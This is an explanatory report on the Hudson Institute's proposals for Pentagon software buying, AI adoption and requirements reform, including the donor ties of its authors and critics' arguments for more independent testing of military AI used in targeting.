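# The Hudson Institute on Pentagon Software Buying, AI Adoption and Joint Command and Control

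## Hudson's defense analysts and how the Pentagon buys

The Hudson Institute is a conservative think tank in Washington that works on foreign policy, defense and economics. Since 2021 a small group of its analysts and their co-authors have argued that the US military loses time to its rivals because of how it buys. The Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys software, sets requirements and spends money much as it would for a ship. The group wants program offices to update software continuously, draw requirements from experiments and move money as needs change. It also wants the armed services to connect their command systems one mission at a time. It judges a force mainly by its adaptability, meaning how quickly the force can change its equipment, software and tactics in response to an enemy.

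### The authors and their reports

Most of this work comes from Hudson's Center for Defense Concepts and Technology. Bryan Clark, a retired Navy submariner, directs it. According to his Hudson Institute staff profile, *Bryan Clark*, he led strategy development for the chief of naval operations. From 2013 to 2019 he worked at another think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, where he ran studies for Pentagon offices and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research.

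Dan Patt, an aerospace engineer, is an author of every report listed below. He was deputy director of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, whose projects ranged from command and control to electronic warfare. He also co-founded and ran the warehouse robotics company Vecna.

William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a former Senate staff member and Pentagon official, writes with Patt on budgets and requirements. Jason Weiss, once the Pentagon's chief software officer, was chief software officer at the company Conquest Cyber when he and Patt published on software. Ellen Lord, another co-author, ran Pentagon acquisition as an under secretary and set up the Adaptive Acquisition Framework, a set of buying routes that includes one for software.

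The main reports are these:

- *Competing in Time* (2021), by Greenwalt and Patt: slow budgeting costs the military its lead, so officials need more freedom to move money.
- *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare* (2021), by Clark, Patt and Timothy Walton: command systems should give US commanders more options than their opponents have.
- *Advancing Decision-Centric Warfare* (2021), by Clark, Patt and Walton: the Pentagon should design forces and connect them around particular missions.
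- *Software Defines Tactics* (2022), by Weiss and Patt: a handbook for program offices on buying software that can keep changing.
- *Unalone and Unafraid* (2023), by Clark and Patt: a plan for fitting uncrewed systems into existing forces.
- *Hedging Bets* (2024), by Clark and Patt: the Pentagon should build smaller, specialized forces as a hedge against the most dangerous scenarios.
- *Required to Fail* (2025), by Greenwalt and Patt: experiments should replace the Pentagon's paper process for joint requirements.

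### Outside interests and donors

Several of these people have a commercial stake in the subject. According to his Hudson Institute profile, *Dan Patt*, Patt supports strategy at STR, a defense technology firm, and the automation and technology investments of Thomas H. Lee Partners, a private-equity firm. Both firms could benefit if the Pentagon bought more software from more companies. In *Too Critical to Fail*, his written statement to a House Armed Services subcommittee, Patt (2024) mentioned STR but not Thomas H. Lee, and said he was appearing in an individual capacity.

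The center also has ties to industry. Its first board of advisors, which Hudson announced in *Hudson Launches New Center for Defense Concepts and Technology*, included executives of the weapons company Anduril, the electronics supplier Mercury Systems and the software firm Rebellion Defense. Hudson runs a conference series called Apex with Clarion Defence, which organizes arms fairs. The *Apex Defense Conference 2026* brought military users and acquisition staff together with startups and investors. Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), a June event in the same series, paired Patt with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. It also included a panel with people from Lockheed Martin, General Atomics, the uncrewed-boat maker Saronic and a wireless-technology consortium, and the organizers invited companies to inquire about sponsoring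 the 2027 conference.

Hudson Institute's *2024 Annual Report* lists donors in bands by amount given. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman each gave $100,000 or more, and Boeing and General Dynamics each gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Together these four contractors gave at least $300,000, and could have given much more because the top band has no ceiling. Palantir, Clarion and the counter-drone company Epirus each gave between $20,000 and $49,999. Corporations of every kind supplied 15 percent of that year's $32.9 million in revenue, or about $4.9 million, while investments supplied 44 percent.

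Palantir, whose Maven Smart System the Pentagon now uses widely for planning and operations, has several ties to Hudson. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, joined Hudson's board in 2024 and personally gave at least $100,000. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the subcommittee that heard Patt's testimony, left Congress that year and became both a distinguished fellow at Hudson and Palantir's head of defense. Hudson's leaders wrote in the institute's *Annual Report 2025* that they were proud to honor Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, at their gala. They added that several colleagues had taken government posts, some at the Pentagon.

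This is fairly open by Washington standards. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that campaigns against what it regards as a militarized foreign policy, rated 50 institutions on donor transparency in *Big Ideas and Big Money*. It gave Hudson four stars out of five and commended Clark for telling a House committee about funding from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics before a hearing on drone swarms. AEI, Greenwalt's institute, got no stars. It still disclosed no donors in March 2026, according to Quincy's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), so readers cannot check its funding in the same way. The Intercept (2021) wrote that Hudson relied heavily on Pentagon funding, but government money made up 1 percent of Hudson's revenue in 2024, though the share may have been larger in 2021.

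Who paid for the research does not determine whether a claim is true. Anyone can check a claim about how long a security approval takes, for example, against an audit. Funding is more likely to affect which questions analysts take up and which criticisms they leave out, and that is hard to detect in a finished report. Quincy Institute researchers cite interviews in which staff at think tanks working on nuclear policy said they censored themselves for fear of losing donors. The researchers also say their own data do not imply causation, since donors may seek out people who already agree with them.

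In Hudson's case, the interests involved partly conflict. Patt told Congress that the software of Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter was an example of "software done wrong". He also said that one more prime contractor (a company that holds the main contract for a weapon) would not meet the military's needs, and called for hundreds or thousands of specialized suppliers. A traditional contractor would be unlikely to pay for that advice, but newer software firms and their investors would profit from it, and Patt's outside work is closer to them. The claims about how ready commercial software is and how safely the Pentagon could speed up its approval therefore call for the most care.

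### From requirement to contract

The Pentagon normally buys weapons and equipment in three steps. If the Army wants a radio that resists jamming, for example, officials approve a requirement for it, the Pentagon and Congress budget the money, and a program office awards a contract.

Before the Army can buy a radio, it needs a requirement, an official statement of what the radio must do, including its range, weight and how much interference it must survive. The Army is a service, one of the armed forces that buy most equipment and train the units that use it. The combatant commands, the headquarters that would fight with forces from all the services in a region or function, buy little themselves. The Pentagon long relied on the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) to reconcile what the services wanted with what a joint force needed. Under JCIDS, a service submitted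 documents describing a gap in its abilities and the performance it wanted from a new system, and a council of senior officers from all the services reviewed and approved them. In August 2025 the Pentagon ordered JCIDS closed.

The Pentagon funds its programs through Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE), a multiyear cycle. In planning, the Pentagon's leaders set priorities. In programming, the services fit their programs into a five-year spending plan. In budgeting, the first year of that plan becomes the request that the president sends to Congress, and in execution the Pentagon spends what Congress has appropriated. A new program that enters at the start of the cycle usually receives its first funding about two years later.

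The money also comes in legal categories, which officials call colors. Research money pays for developing the radio, procurement money for buying it in quantity, and operations money for keeping it running, and each kind expires on its own schedule. The boundaries are usually clear for hardware, but Patt quotes a 2023 case from a congressional commission on PPBE in which they were unclear for software. A business system needed a patch, and financial managers and lawyers spent considerable time working out which parts were upgrades, payable from research funds, and which were maintenance, payable from operations funds. The programmers saw no such difference. The program then had to realign its funds to pay for the whole patch, which delayed the work while the operations money was close to expiring.

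Once a program office has a requirement and the right color of money, it can ask for bids, choose a company and sign a contract. The office answers to a program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs. The company develops the radio, testers try it, and the Army begins to receive it. If the radio runs software, it also needs an authority to operate (ATO), the security approval required before software runs on a military network. Nearly every program needs one. In *Software Defines Tactics*, Weiss and Patt count some software activity in all 83 of the Pentagon's major acquisition programs. Patt told Congress that an ATO can take months or even years, and that programs and services lack a way to accept one another's approvals, so a supplier may have to repeat the same review for the next customer.

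These steps work reasonably well for a ship but less well for a radio. A ship costs billions, serves for decades and is hard to alter after launch, so it makes sense to debate it first, and the budget categories let Congress see what it is paying for. Patt, citing Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, told Congress that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before Russian electronic warfare forces its users to reprogram or replace it. At that rate, they would have to do so about eight times during a two-year wait for money. The comparison is a little unfair, because a service can update radios it already owns and has emergency procedures for urgent needs, but it shows roughly how far funding can lag behind changes on the battlefield.

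Because each service buys its own equipment through these steps, one service's sensors often cannot pass data to another's weapons. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which the Pentagon called JADC2 until 2023, is the effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and allies.

### Mosaic and decision-centric warfare

The proposals about buying rest on a view of how wars are won, and part of that view predates the Hudson center. At DARPA, Patt launched an initiative called Mosaic Warfare, which proposed building a force from many small parts that commanders can recombine like tiles in a mosaic. The military had previously relied on a few large platforms that each do everything.

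A hypothetical example shows the attraction. Five aircraft each carry a sensor, a radio relay and a missile launcher, so each can complete a kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. If the enemy knocks out the sensor on one aircraft, the relay on another and the launcher on a third, only two aircraft can still complete a chain alone. If the same equipment is instead spread across fifteen drones and trucks, each carrying one item and able to work with any other, commanders start with 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible chains. After the same three losses, they have four of each component, which leaves 64 possible chains and lets them run four at once. The enemy also has a harder time predicting which combination they will use.

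The arithmetic depends on two conditions that are hard to meet. Every part must be able to exchange data with every other despite jamming, and somebody must pick a good combination out of 125 in time to use it. Clark, Patt and Walton worked on the second problem at Hudson under the name decision-centric warfare. They argue that the side with more options, and that switches among them faster, gains the advantage because its opponent must prepare for more possibilities while its own choices narrow. They contrast this with attrition, in which each side tries to destroy the other's forces faster than it loses its own.

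The concept led directly to questions about command and control. Clark and Patt discussed it at a March 2021 Hudson event, *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare and the Future of Joint Command and Control* (2021), with the general responsible for command and control on the Joint Staff, a former deputy secretary of defense and the head of Patt's old office at DARPA. Hudson justified the discussion by arguing that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can use the advantage of fighting near home to take territory without starting the large war that US forces are best prepared to fight.

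Weiss and Patt write that future advantage is less likely to come from the "mere presence" of robotics or AI than from using such components well within a force design, and above all from being able to keep changing tactics. On this view, a better robot or AI system that nobody can alter gives only a short-lived advantage.

Patt's best evidence again comes from Watling's work on Ukraine. Excalibur, a precision artillery shell, hit its targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukrainian forces first used it, but 6 percent of the time six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted their electronic warfare. Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones reached about 50 percent efficiency, while units that waited for a company to make the changes struggled to reach 20 percent. The Excalibur figures are good evidence that a fixed advantage decays, but weaker evidence for a software remedy,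 because a shell that has lost its satellite signal may need a different antenna or seeker. The drone figures are more relevant to that remedy, though units with their own programmers may well have been better led and supplied too.

At Hudson's June 2026 event, Sam Lisbonne, Saronic's vice president of product, drew two lessons from Ukraine, one about adaptation and the other about mass. The two can conflict because, as he observed, building at scale typically requires identical systems. Saronic's compromise is to build a standard boat in quantity and vary the payloads and software. That works as long as the enemy's countermeasure targets the payloads or software, but if it exploits a weakness in the hull, the company has to change the production line.

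## Buying software that can keep changing, and adopting AI quickly

Changing the software on a boat such as Saronic's is quick only if somebody has kept the source code and the tools to compile it. Patt testified to Congress in 2024 that software is "fluid" during development and "frozen" once deployed. During development, programmers can quickly add features and fix faults in the source code. To deploy the software, they compile that code into instructions for a particular machine. The machine does not carry the source code or the tools, so its crew must wait for whoever has them to make changes.

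Patt's main example of frozen software is the F-35, whose developers plan, build and test its core software in large blocks that take years. In *Compiling Advantage*, a policy memo that grew out of the same hearing, Lord and Patt trace this to early decisions to seek performance from a highly integrated aircraft. In such a design, changing one part can disturb many others, and a better update process can do little to prevent that. In a footnote, Patt attributes delays in the latest upgrade to hardware as well as software. The F-35 shows that the military's software changes slowly, but the Pentagon's buying habits are only part of the reason.

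Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, is a clearer example. Weiss told Breaking Defense that when Russia jammed it in Ukraine, SpaceX changed the software within hours, without needing new satellites. The company held the code, ran the network and could send out the update itself.

Watling's figures on Excalibur shells and Ukrainian drone units point to the same conclusion, but Patt credits Watling without citing a publication. Patt also does not define "efficiency," give the number of drones, or say whether the units flew similar missions. Wartime figures like these can show that a weapon's performance collapses within weeks, and so roughly how fast a remedy has to arrive. But someone would have to compare similar units on the same stretch of front to learn how much of the 30-point gap between units that reprogrammed their own drones and units that waited for suppliers came from programming.

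### Six principles for program offices

Weiss and Patt blame the Pentagon's slowness on a "predilection for prediction," meaning that officials plan software years ahead and then judge program managers by how closely they follow the old plan.

Weiss and Patt compare software delivery to logistics. A logistics officer uses ships, planes and trucks where each fits, and organizes the handoffs between them. A program office likewise has to combine web applications, software embedded in weapons and the middleware that passes data between programs. It may buy source code, a ready-made service or only access to an interface. Weiss and Patt therefore oppose merging the military's many development teams and tools into one standard set.

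They think every program needs a software factory, which consists of the tools, people and processes for writing, testing and delivering updates. They counted at least 30 in the Pentagon in 2022. They want the government to own the factories and contractors to operate them, so that the work can continue when funding is low and expand quickly in a war.

They turn this into six principles, which they call Acquisition Competency Targets for Software (ACTS). Weiss and Patt tell program managers to:

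1. Use a software factory that suits the program. Building one is expensive, so managers should first look for an existing factory that nearly meets their needs and pay to close the gap.
2. Work from the start with the authorizing official, who grants the ATO, toward a continuous ATO. Officials should get used to answering "Yes, if…" and naming their conditions.
3. Own the application programming interfaces (APIs), the defined ways in which other programs exchange data with the software. Weiss and Patt rank these above the source code.
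4. Recruit as a software company would. Kessel Run, an Air Force software factory, used social media to present itself as an exclusive club worth a pay cut to join.
5. Outsource whatever established suppliers can deliver to a measurable standard, and save custom development for needs that are hard to define.
6. Divide applications into defensible parts, so that an intruder who breaks into one does not control the rest. Security specialists call this zero trust.

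The fifth principle depends on what a contract can measure. Lord and Patt give the example of a weather feed with 99.9 percent uptime, which would allow a little under nine hours of outage a year. That requirement is easy to enforce, but it does not measure whether the forecasts are accurate. Accuracy matters far more than uptime for an AI system that identifies targets.

### Approvals, experts and interfaces

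Under an ordinary ATO, an official reviews one version of the software. If the Army's radio needs a patch against a new kind of jamming, the patched version may need another review. With a continuous ATO, the official approves the factory's process instead. A programmer submits the patch, and automated tools build it, scan it for known weaknesses and test it. The program office then sends it to the radios and monitors them for trouble. The Army can learn this way that the patch is safe for its network, but it needs a realistic test to learn whether the patch defeats the jamming.

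Patt also wants reciprocity, meaning that one office accepts another's approval. Lord and Patt would make "yes" the default answer. They argue that a company with an ATO can currently use it as a barrier against competitors without one. But a weakness that one reviewer misses could spread to every office that relies on the review, so reciprocity works best when offices also share the evidence and keep monitoring.

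Lord and Patt's best evidence that approval can be faster comes from inside the Pentagon. An authorizing official in the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had completed more than 2,000 authorizations, typically in six weeks rather than twelve months. Some officials at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the military's networks, could approve only 12 systems a year. Lord and Patt want the most productive officials to train the rest, and the Pentagon's chief information officer to record how many approvals each official grants and how long those approvals take.

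Congress has since written continuous ATOs and reciprocity into law, but practice has changed little. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that a single authorization can still take 12 to 18 months. It cites a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported a timeline under six months and "reciprocity" often meant repeating the whole review. Delay can also weaken security. Joe Kochan, who runs the wireless consortium represented at Hudson's June 2026 event, had heard of a unit that strapped a Starlink terminal to a vehicle to accomplish its mission, which alarmed officials because it bypassed their cybersecurity.

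The Pentagon also needs people who can judge what it is buying. Lord and Patt write that it often takes six to eight months to bring in a highly qualified candidate, even with leaders' support. They propose more fixed-term appointments like those at DARPA, where staff know they have limited time to make a difference. At Kessel Run, temporary experts spotted a design error early enough to save millions of dollars. But Kane and Chaudhry report that engineers wait most of a year for a security clearance before they can start meaningful work, which could use up much of a short appointment.

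Patt argues that the Pentagon should obtain the interfaces to its systems instead of trying to own all their source code. With the interface to a radio, for example, the Army could connect a new supplier's jamming detector without asking the radio's maker. Congress called for shared repositories of such interfaces in 2021, but in 2024 the Pentagon still had none. Patt's advice also benefits software companies, which would keep their code, and it is hard to reconcile with his evidence from Ukraine, where units reprogram their own drones. Those units need to change what the software does, and an interface allows that only as far as its designer intended. For equipment that troops must alter at the front, the Pentagon may need the source code too, or at least a contractual right to modify it.

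### From software to AI

Patt told Congress, "We can't lead in AI if we don't get software right." Weiss and Patt describe a loop in which software produces data, developers use the data to train AI models, and the models must go back into software before anyone can use them. Suppose a drone carries a model that recognizes armored vehicles, and the enemy starts covering its vehicles with new netting. Crews have to collect images, developers have to retrain the model, and the program office has to install the new version on the drones. If installation takes a year, the collection and retraining are wasted. Lord and Patt add that developers need continuing access to military data, which the Pentagon often fails to arrange. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon's contracts often leave it unable to train AI on data from its own operations.

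GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's fastest AI rollout, gives staff a chat interface to commercial AI models. Michael told Patt at the Hudson Institute event that 80,000 of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI in December 2025, and that 1.5 million were using it every day by June 2026, after the Pentagon put Google's Gemini on its unclassified networks. He said that using it to draft reports to Congress cut staff time from 200 hours to five. These are Michael's own figures, and the number of users does not show whether their work improved. But they suggest that the Pentagon can roll out a finished commercial service widely in six months without first reforming how it updates weapons. Patt's claim about software applies mainly to AI inside military systems.

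Patt was interviewing Michael, so his questions do not establish a Hudson position, but several were pointed. When Michael said the previous administration had no real AI strategy, Patt replied that he had printed out the strategy and read it. Michael then said his own strategy differed because it started with what troops need and used "pace-setting projects" such as GenAI.mil. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of these projects and had said nothing about their status by mid-August.

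Patt also asked about hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact, and whether employees stay engaged with work they hand to a model. Michael said that everything carries risk, that 50,000 people had signed up for training, and that written policies govern AI much as they govern web browsers. The browser comparison fits misuse better than error because an AI model, unlike a browser, can insert an invented figure into a report to Congress.

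### AI in targeting

The stakes are higher in targeting. Michael said that a group of specialists develops target lists "independently of AI", and that AI then helps decide when to strike, given the weather and the position of friendly forces. When a reporter asked about the war with Iran, he said he could not discuss how the military was using AI, but repeated that the lists did not come from it.

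Kane and Chaudhry give a different account. They write that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, used Anthropic's AI model Claude through the Maven Smart System to produce and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign against Iran. The accounts may be partly compatible if Michael meant the list that commanders approve and Kane and Chaudhry meant the candidates put before them. But Michael described AI as helping only after people had chosen a target, while Kane and Chaudhry say it helped produce the options. The Pentagon could settle the matter by disclosing which steps the software performed and who checked them.

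There is less doubt that AI speeds up targeting. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Steckler, 2026), cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. According to the official, computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, points out that faster strikes did not bring strategic success in Iran.

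Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over who may limit such uses. Anthropic insisted on contract terms that would keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which Patt said would sound reasonable to the average American. Michael answered that the law already bars the department from domestic surveillance and that Congress, not a company, should set the rules. On weapons, he argued that nobody can foresee every case, and that some defenses, such as those against a hypersonic missile, may have to act before a person can. He also feared that a supplier could build in a restriction that stopped its model working during a war. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and expanded the list of companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. By June, Michael said, it had moved at least two-thirds of the work elsewhere. Kane and Chaudhry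 think Anthropic's position implies that the government could not be trusted to use the technology lawfully. Like Michael, they see a problem with leaving such decisions to companies, but they argue that the government has a weaker claim to decide alone while it cannot properly test what it buys.

### The case for more testing

Kane, a former government adviser, and Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI safety, call the removal of many barriers long overdue. But they object that the Pentagon told its offices to deploy new frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of release while it was shrinking the staff who could test them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing. Kane and Chaudhry put the cut at about half, while Steckler puts it at nearly 74 percent. The office has since dropped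 nearly 100 programs from its oversight list.

In 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, the most worrying figures in the paper. Developers may well have closed the gap since then, and an identification is not yet a decision to strike. But Kane and Chaudhry write that the department has no independent way to measure whether the gap has closed, and relies on suppliers to assess their own products.

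The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar shortage in the Responsible AI Division, which is meant to help make military AI safe and trustworthy. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, Pentagon officials put the number of AI uses across the department at 378. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. That gap began under the previous administration, so the current drive for speed cannot fully explain it. Officials told GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had interfered.

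More testing would not catch everything. Kane and Chaudhry cite the Patriot air defense batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. Operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system and could not question its output when its assumptions failed. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Patriot had already been tested for decades, but nobody had examined how operators and machine would behave together in those conditions. Kane and Chaudhry therefore want tests of how closely people check AI recommendations at wartime speed.

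Faster approval would not be enough to get AI into use either. Steckler lists eight kinds of obstacle: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units and human oversight. Hudson's software proposals deal mainly with bureaucracy and, through hiring and training, with culture. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces, a US warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Evidence that the software worked might have changed the captain's decision, but a quicker ATO would not have, because the update had already reached the ship.

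### Telling useful reviews from delay

Hudson's analysts and their critics are closer on security approvals than they first appear. Kane and Chaudhry would give fast-changing AI models provisional approval by default and monitor them continuously, which resembles Hudson's continuous ATO. They would not relax capability evaluation, the separate check of whether a system does what its supplier claims and how it fails. Lord and Patt do not propose abolishing testing either, and they praise the automated tests commercial developers use. But automated tools run only tests somebody has written, and Lord and Patt say little about who, independent of the supplier, should write them for AI.

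The length of a review is a poor guide to its value. Steckler describes the Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that first flew in 2013 and, after more development and assessment, was ready for operations in 2019. Accidents still grounded the fleet in 2020. Ukraine has cut its testing and approval of uncrewed systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." That is reasonable for a cheap drone with a human pilot, but much less so for software that helps choose targets, because the first sign of a fault may be a strike on the wrong building. Realistic testing seems to matter more than long testing. Stecklerblames the poor performance of the Switchblade, an American attack drone, in Ukraine partly on initial testing that had not prepared it for heavy jamming.

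The catalog that Lord and Patt propose would track how many approvals officials grant and how quickly. To show which reviews are worth the time they take, it should also list the faults that reviewers found, whether those faults changed a decision, and the faults that appeared later in service. The Pentagon could then compare systems approved in six weeks with similar ones that took a year. The similarity matters because the fastest offices may receive simpler software. If the slower group had as many breaches and serious failures, the extra months probably brought no benefit. A review that rarely finds a fault may still be useful if suppliers fix their products beforehand because they expect it.

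The most useful data on AI would come from repeating the 18th Airborne Corps comparison with every new version of a model, using classified operational data and evaluators independent of the supplier. If a model matched experienced analysts in several such tests, there would be a strong case for deploying it faster. One that still trailed them by 24 points should not be used for targeting. As of August 2026, the latest public result was from 2024.

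## Who sets requirements and who moves the money

The Army would need a budget line before it could buy an AI model, even one that matched experienced analysts in every test, and officials would normally have had to request the money about two years earlier. In *Competing in Time*, Greenwalt and Patt argue that this schedule delays good ideas and makes officials pick a solution before they have tried any.

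### Budgets that fix the answer early

The Pentagon asks Congress for research money in program elements, budget lines that each cover a particular program or type of work. To get a new missile into the plan, a service has to describe what it will build and estimate the cost over five years. If a trial in the second year shows that a cheap drone would do the job better, the money is still assigned to the missile, and moving a large sum takes approval inside the Pentagon and from committees in Congress. A manager who asks for the change may lose the money altogether, so it is safer to keep building the missile.

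Greenwalt and Patt rest much of their case on development times. When Hudson Institute announced their report, it wrote that the Pentagon now takes seven years on average to reach a result it could reach in about a year in 1950, and blamed a 60-year-old system for allocating money. Lofgren (2021), who wrote a daily blog on weapons buying, reported averages that the Pentagon's research chief disclosed in 2018, about sixteen years for the United States and roughly half that for China. The two American averages are so far apart that they must cover different stretches of the work. Both fit the argument that budgeting slows innovation, but also the simpler explanation that modern weapons are harder to build than those of 1950.

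*The Pentagon Needs Budget Agility to Compete with China*, a February 2021 Hudson Institute article, proposed a pilot in which Congress would fund some work through "mission elements," which would constrain officials less than program elements do. Congress might, for example, provide money for sinking ships in the western Pacific, and officials could shift it between a missile, a drone and targeting software as trials showed what worked. In return, lawmakers would get clearer reports on where the money went and what it achieved. The article also called for a commission on budgeting, and Congress later created one. Hudson was not alone in asking. Lofgren counted three reports on defense budget reform within two weeks that winter.

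That commission supplied the example of the 2023 software patch, whose funding lawyers had to split between research and operations money. The underlying problem, which Patt quoted to Congress, is that nobody can predict the right split when building the budget. Suppose a program office expects $10 million of software work and asks for $6 million in research money and $4 million in operations money. Two years later the work costs $10 million as planned, but the lawyers class $7 million of it as maintenance. The office is $3 million short of operations money and has $3 million of research money that it cannot spend on the work.

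Patt favors a pilot called Budget Activity 8, which lets a software program pay for development, purchase and upkeep from one account. He thinks such flexibility matters most to offices like the Navy's integrated warfare systems office, which manages more than 140 programs and could move money to whichever needed it most.

Congress would give up some control in exchange. Lawmakers recently withheld half the continued funding for the Army's new command system until the Army supplied detailed spending plans and evidence that the system was secure, according to The Washington Times (2026). If the Army could draw on a broad mission fund, it might cover such a gap with money from another project, and withholding funds would put much less pressure on it. Congress would learn about the problem through better reporting but would not have the same means of correcting it.

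### The case against JCIDS

Flexible funding helps little if a program must still meet a specification that officials wrote years earlier. The Pentagon created the JCIDS requirements process in 2003, partly to give combatant commanders a say in what the services bought. In February 2025 Patt and Greenwalt, in *Required to Fail*, called for abolishing it immediately, without further study or a transition period. They wrote that validating a requirement took more than 800 days, and that the delay was an "existential threat" to America's military advantage.

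Even after the delay, a validated requirement came with no money and no manager responsible for meeting it. JCIDS also had no way to retire old requirements, so the list kept growing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* recounts the authors' further complaint that the process fixed technical specifications before anyone had tested the idea in the field.

In *The Pentagon's joint requirements process must go*, Greenwalt and Patt describe how engineers found that the F-35's combat radius was 584 nautical miles, six short of the requirement. This shortfall of about one percent led to nearly a year of argument that reached the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Greenwalt and Patt do not believe the six miles mattered strategically. A fixed requirement does stop a contractor from reducing performance a little each year, but someone should have been able to waive this one quickly.

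Greenwalt and Patt also no longer believed that JCIDS could be fixed. Defense News reports that they counted at least ten failed attempts to reform it. They listed five senior officers, from General James Cartwright to Admiral Christopher Grady, who had promised to fix the system or get rid of it.

They proposed replacing it with a process that starts with a problem from a combatant command. A small organization would then test prototypes and existing equipment with the people who would use them, and a central reserve would pay for what worked. They expected the services to cooperate because a service's budget would grow if it found something useful to the whole force. Their model was the emergency effort during the Iraq War that produced heavily armored trucks to protect troops from roadside bombs.

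### Where the 800 days came from

The 800-day figure most likely comes from *Report on Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* by Mansouri, McGrath and colleagues (2022), which the Pentagon commissioned after Congress demanded an assessment. The researchers modeled the process using the time that 20 Navy documents, submitted between 2016 and 2021, had spent at each step, and calculated an average of 852 days. The documents were classified, so the researchers could not see how complex each requirement was. They treated the sample as representative but warned that it was limited.

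The 852 days also cover two consecutive documents, one on the gap in the military's abilities and one on the new system's performance. The first alone took more than 400 days, much of it spent waiting for reviews and approvals.

This probably explains an inconsistency in *Required to Fail*. The paper says the process takes 800 days, a little over 26 months, but also gives a range of 8 to 25 months and an average of 17 months for programs that left it in 2015. The shorter figures look like times for one document, and the longer one like the time for both.

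An earlier GAO audit supports the complaint that JCIDS was slow, but not a precise figure for the delay. The Joint Staff had no evidence to support its 103-day target for reviewing a document and had never measured how long reviews took. None of the documents GAO examined met the target. The best-known measure of the delay is based on 20 documents from one service.

The same study also weakens the case for abolishing JCIDS. Its researchers probably supplied the most-quoted number against the system, yet they recommended that the Pentagon keep it and shorten it. In their simulation, merging the two documents cut the average time from 852 days to 444, and wider use of special operations forces' short form cut it to 309. These savings are modeled, and Greenwalt and Patt could fairly answer that ten earlier reforms had promised something similar.

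### Ukraine and the need for a joint process

Clark and Patt made a different case for experiments that same month in *The Pentagon should abandon Soviet-era centralized planning*, published in DefenseScoop. They wrote that the requirements system Ukraine inherited from Moscow had left 87 percent of its military's needs unmet. Ukrainian commanders now work out problems with drone pilots and data scientists, then go to government offices that can pay for a solution. A new drone can reach the front in months, and one volunteer team prototyped a cruise missile in a year and a half.

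Their best example is Delta, a system that shows troops where friendly and enemy forces are. Programmers began with a single map and added features as soldiers asked for them. In NATO exercises in 2023, Delta exchanged data with F-16 fighters and with Polish artillery software, although no committee had first set a universal standard for it.

Delta is good evidence that systems can be made to work together after they are in use, but it is less clear that the Pentagon could copy Ukraine's conditions. Ukraine is fighting one enemy on its own territory, and its soldiers find out within days whether a drone works. American officials have to prepare for several possible wars, and a peacetime experiment cannot fully reproduce an enemy who is trying to defeat the equipment. Ukraine's officials could also pay for what the troops chose, which matters as much as who wrote the requirement.

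The other side points to what happens when services choose separately. Mansouri and colleagues recall the second battle of Fallujah in 2004, where Army and Marine units fought side by side but struggled to communicate. The Army relied on radios while the Marines mainly used internet chat, and the two had different rules for changing frequencies and codes. Each service may have made a sensible choice for its own troops. In its report to Congress under Section 811 of a recent defense act, the Joint Staff also wanted deep change, but warned that JCIDS existed to secure joint capability. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) had earlier judged that the Pentagon's core planning processes were "not irreparably broken" and that starting over would be impractical.

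Greenwalt and Patt do not dispute the need for joint equipment, but they deny that approving documents produced any. The Joint Staff could not easily prove them wrong because it lacked good data on its own process.

### What replaced JCIDS

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS on August 20, 2025. Each service now approves most of its own requirements, and the Joint Staff reviews only those that the law obliges it to, within 15 days. A later copy of the order, Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), sets out four steps for problems that concern the whole force. A hypothetical radio shows how they fit together:

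1. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which used to approve documents under JCIDS, ranks Key Operational Problems once a year. One might be that ground units lose contact with aircraft under heavy jamming.
2. The Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board chooses problems from the top of the list for that year's budget review. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it.
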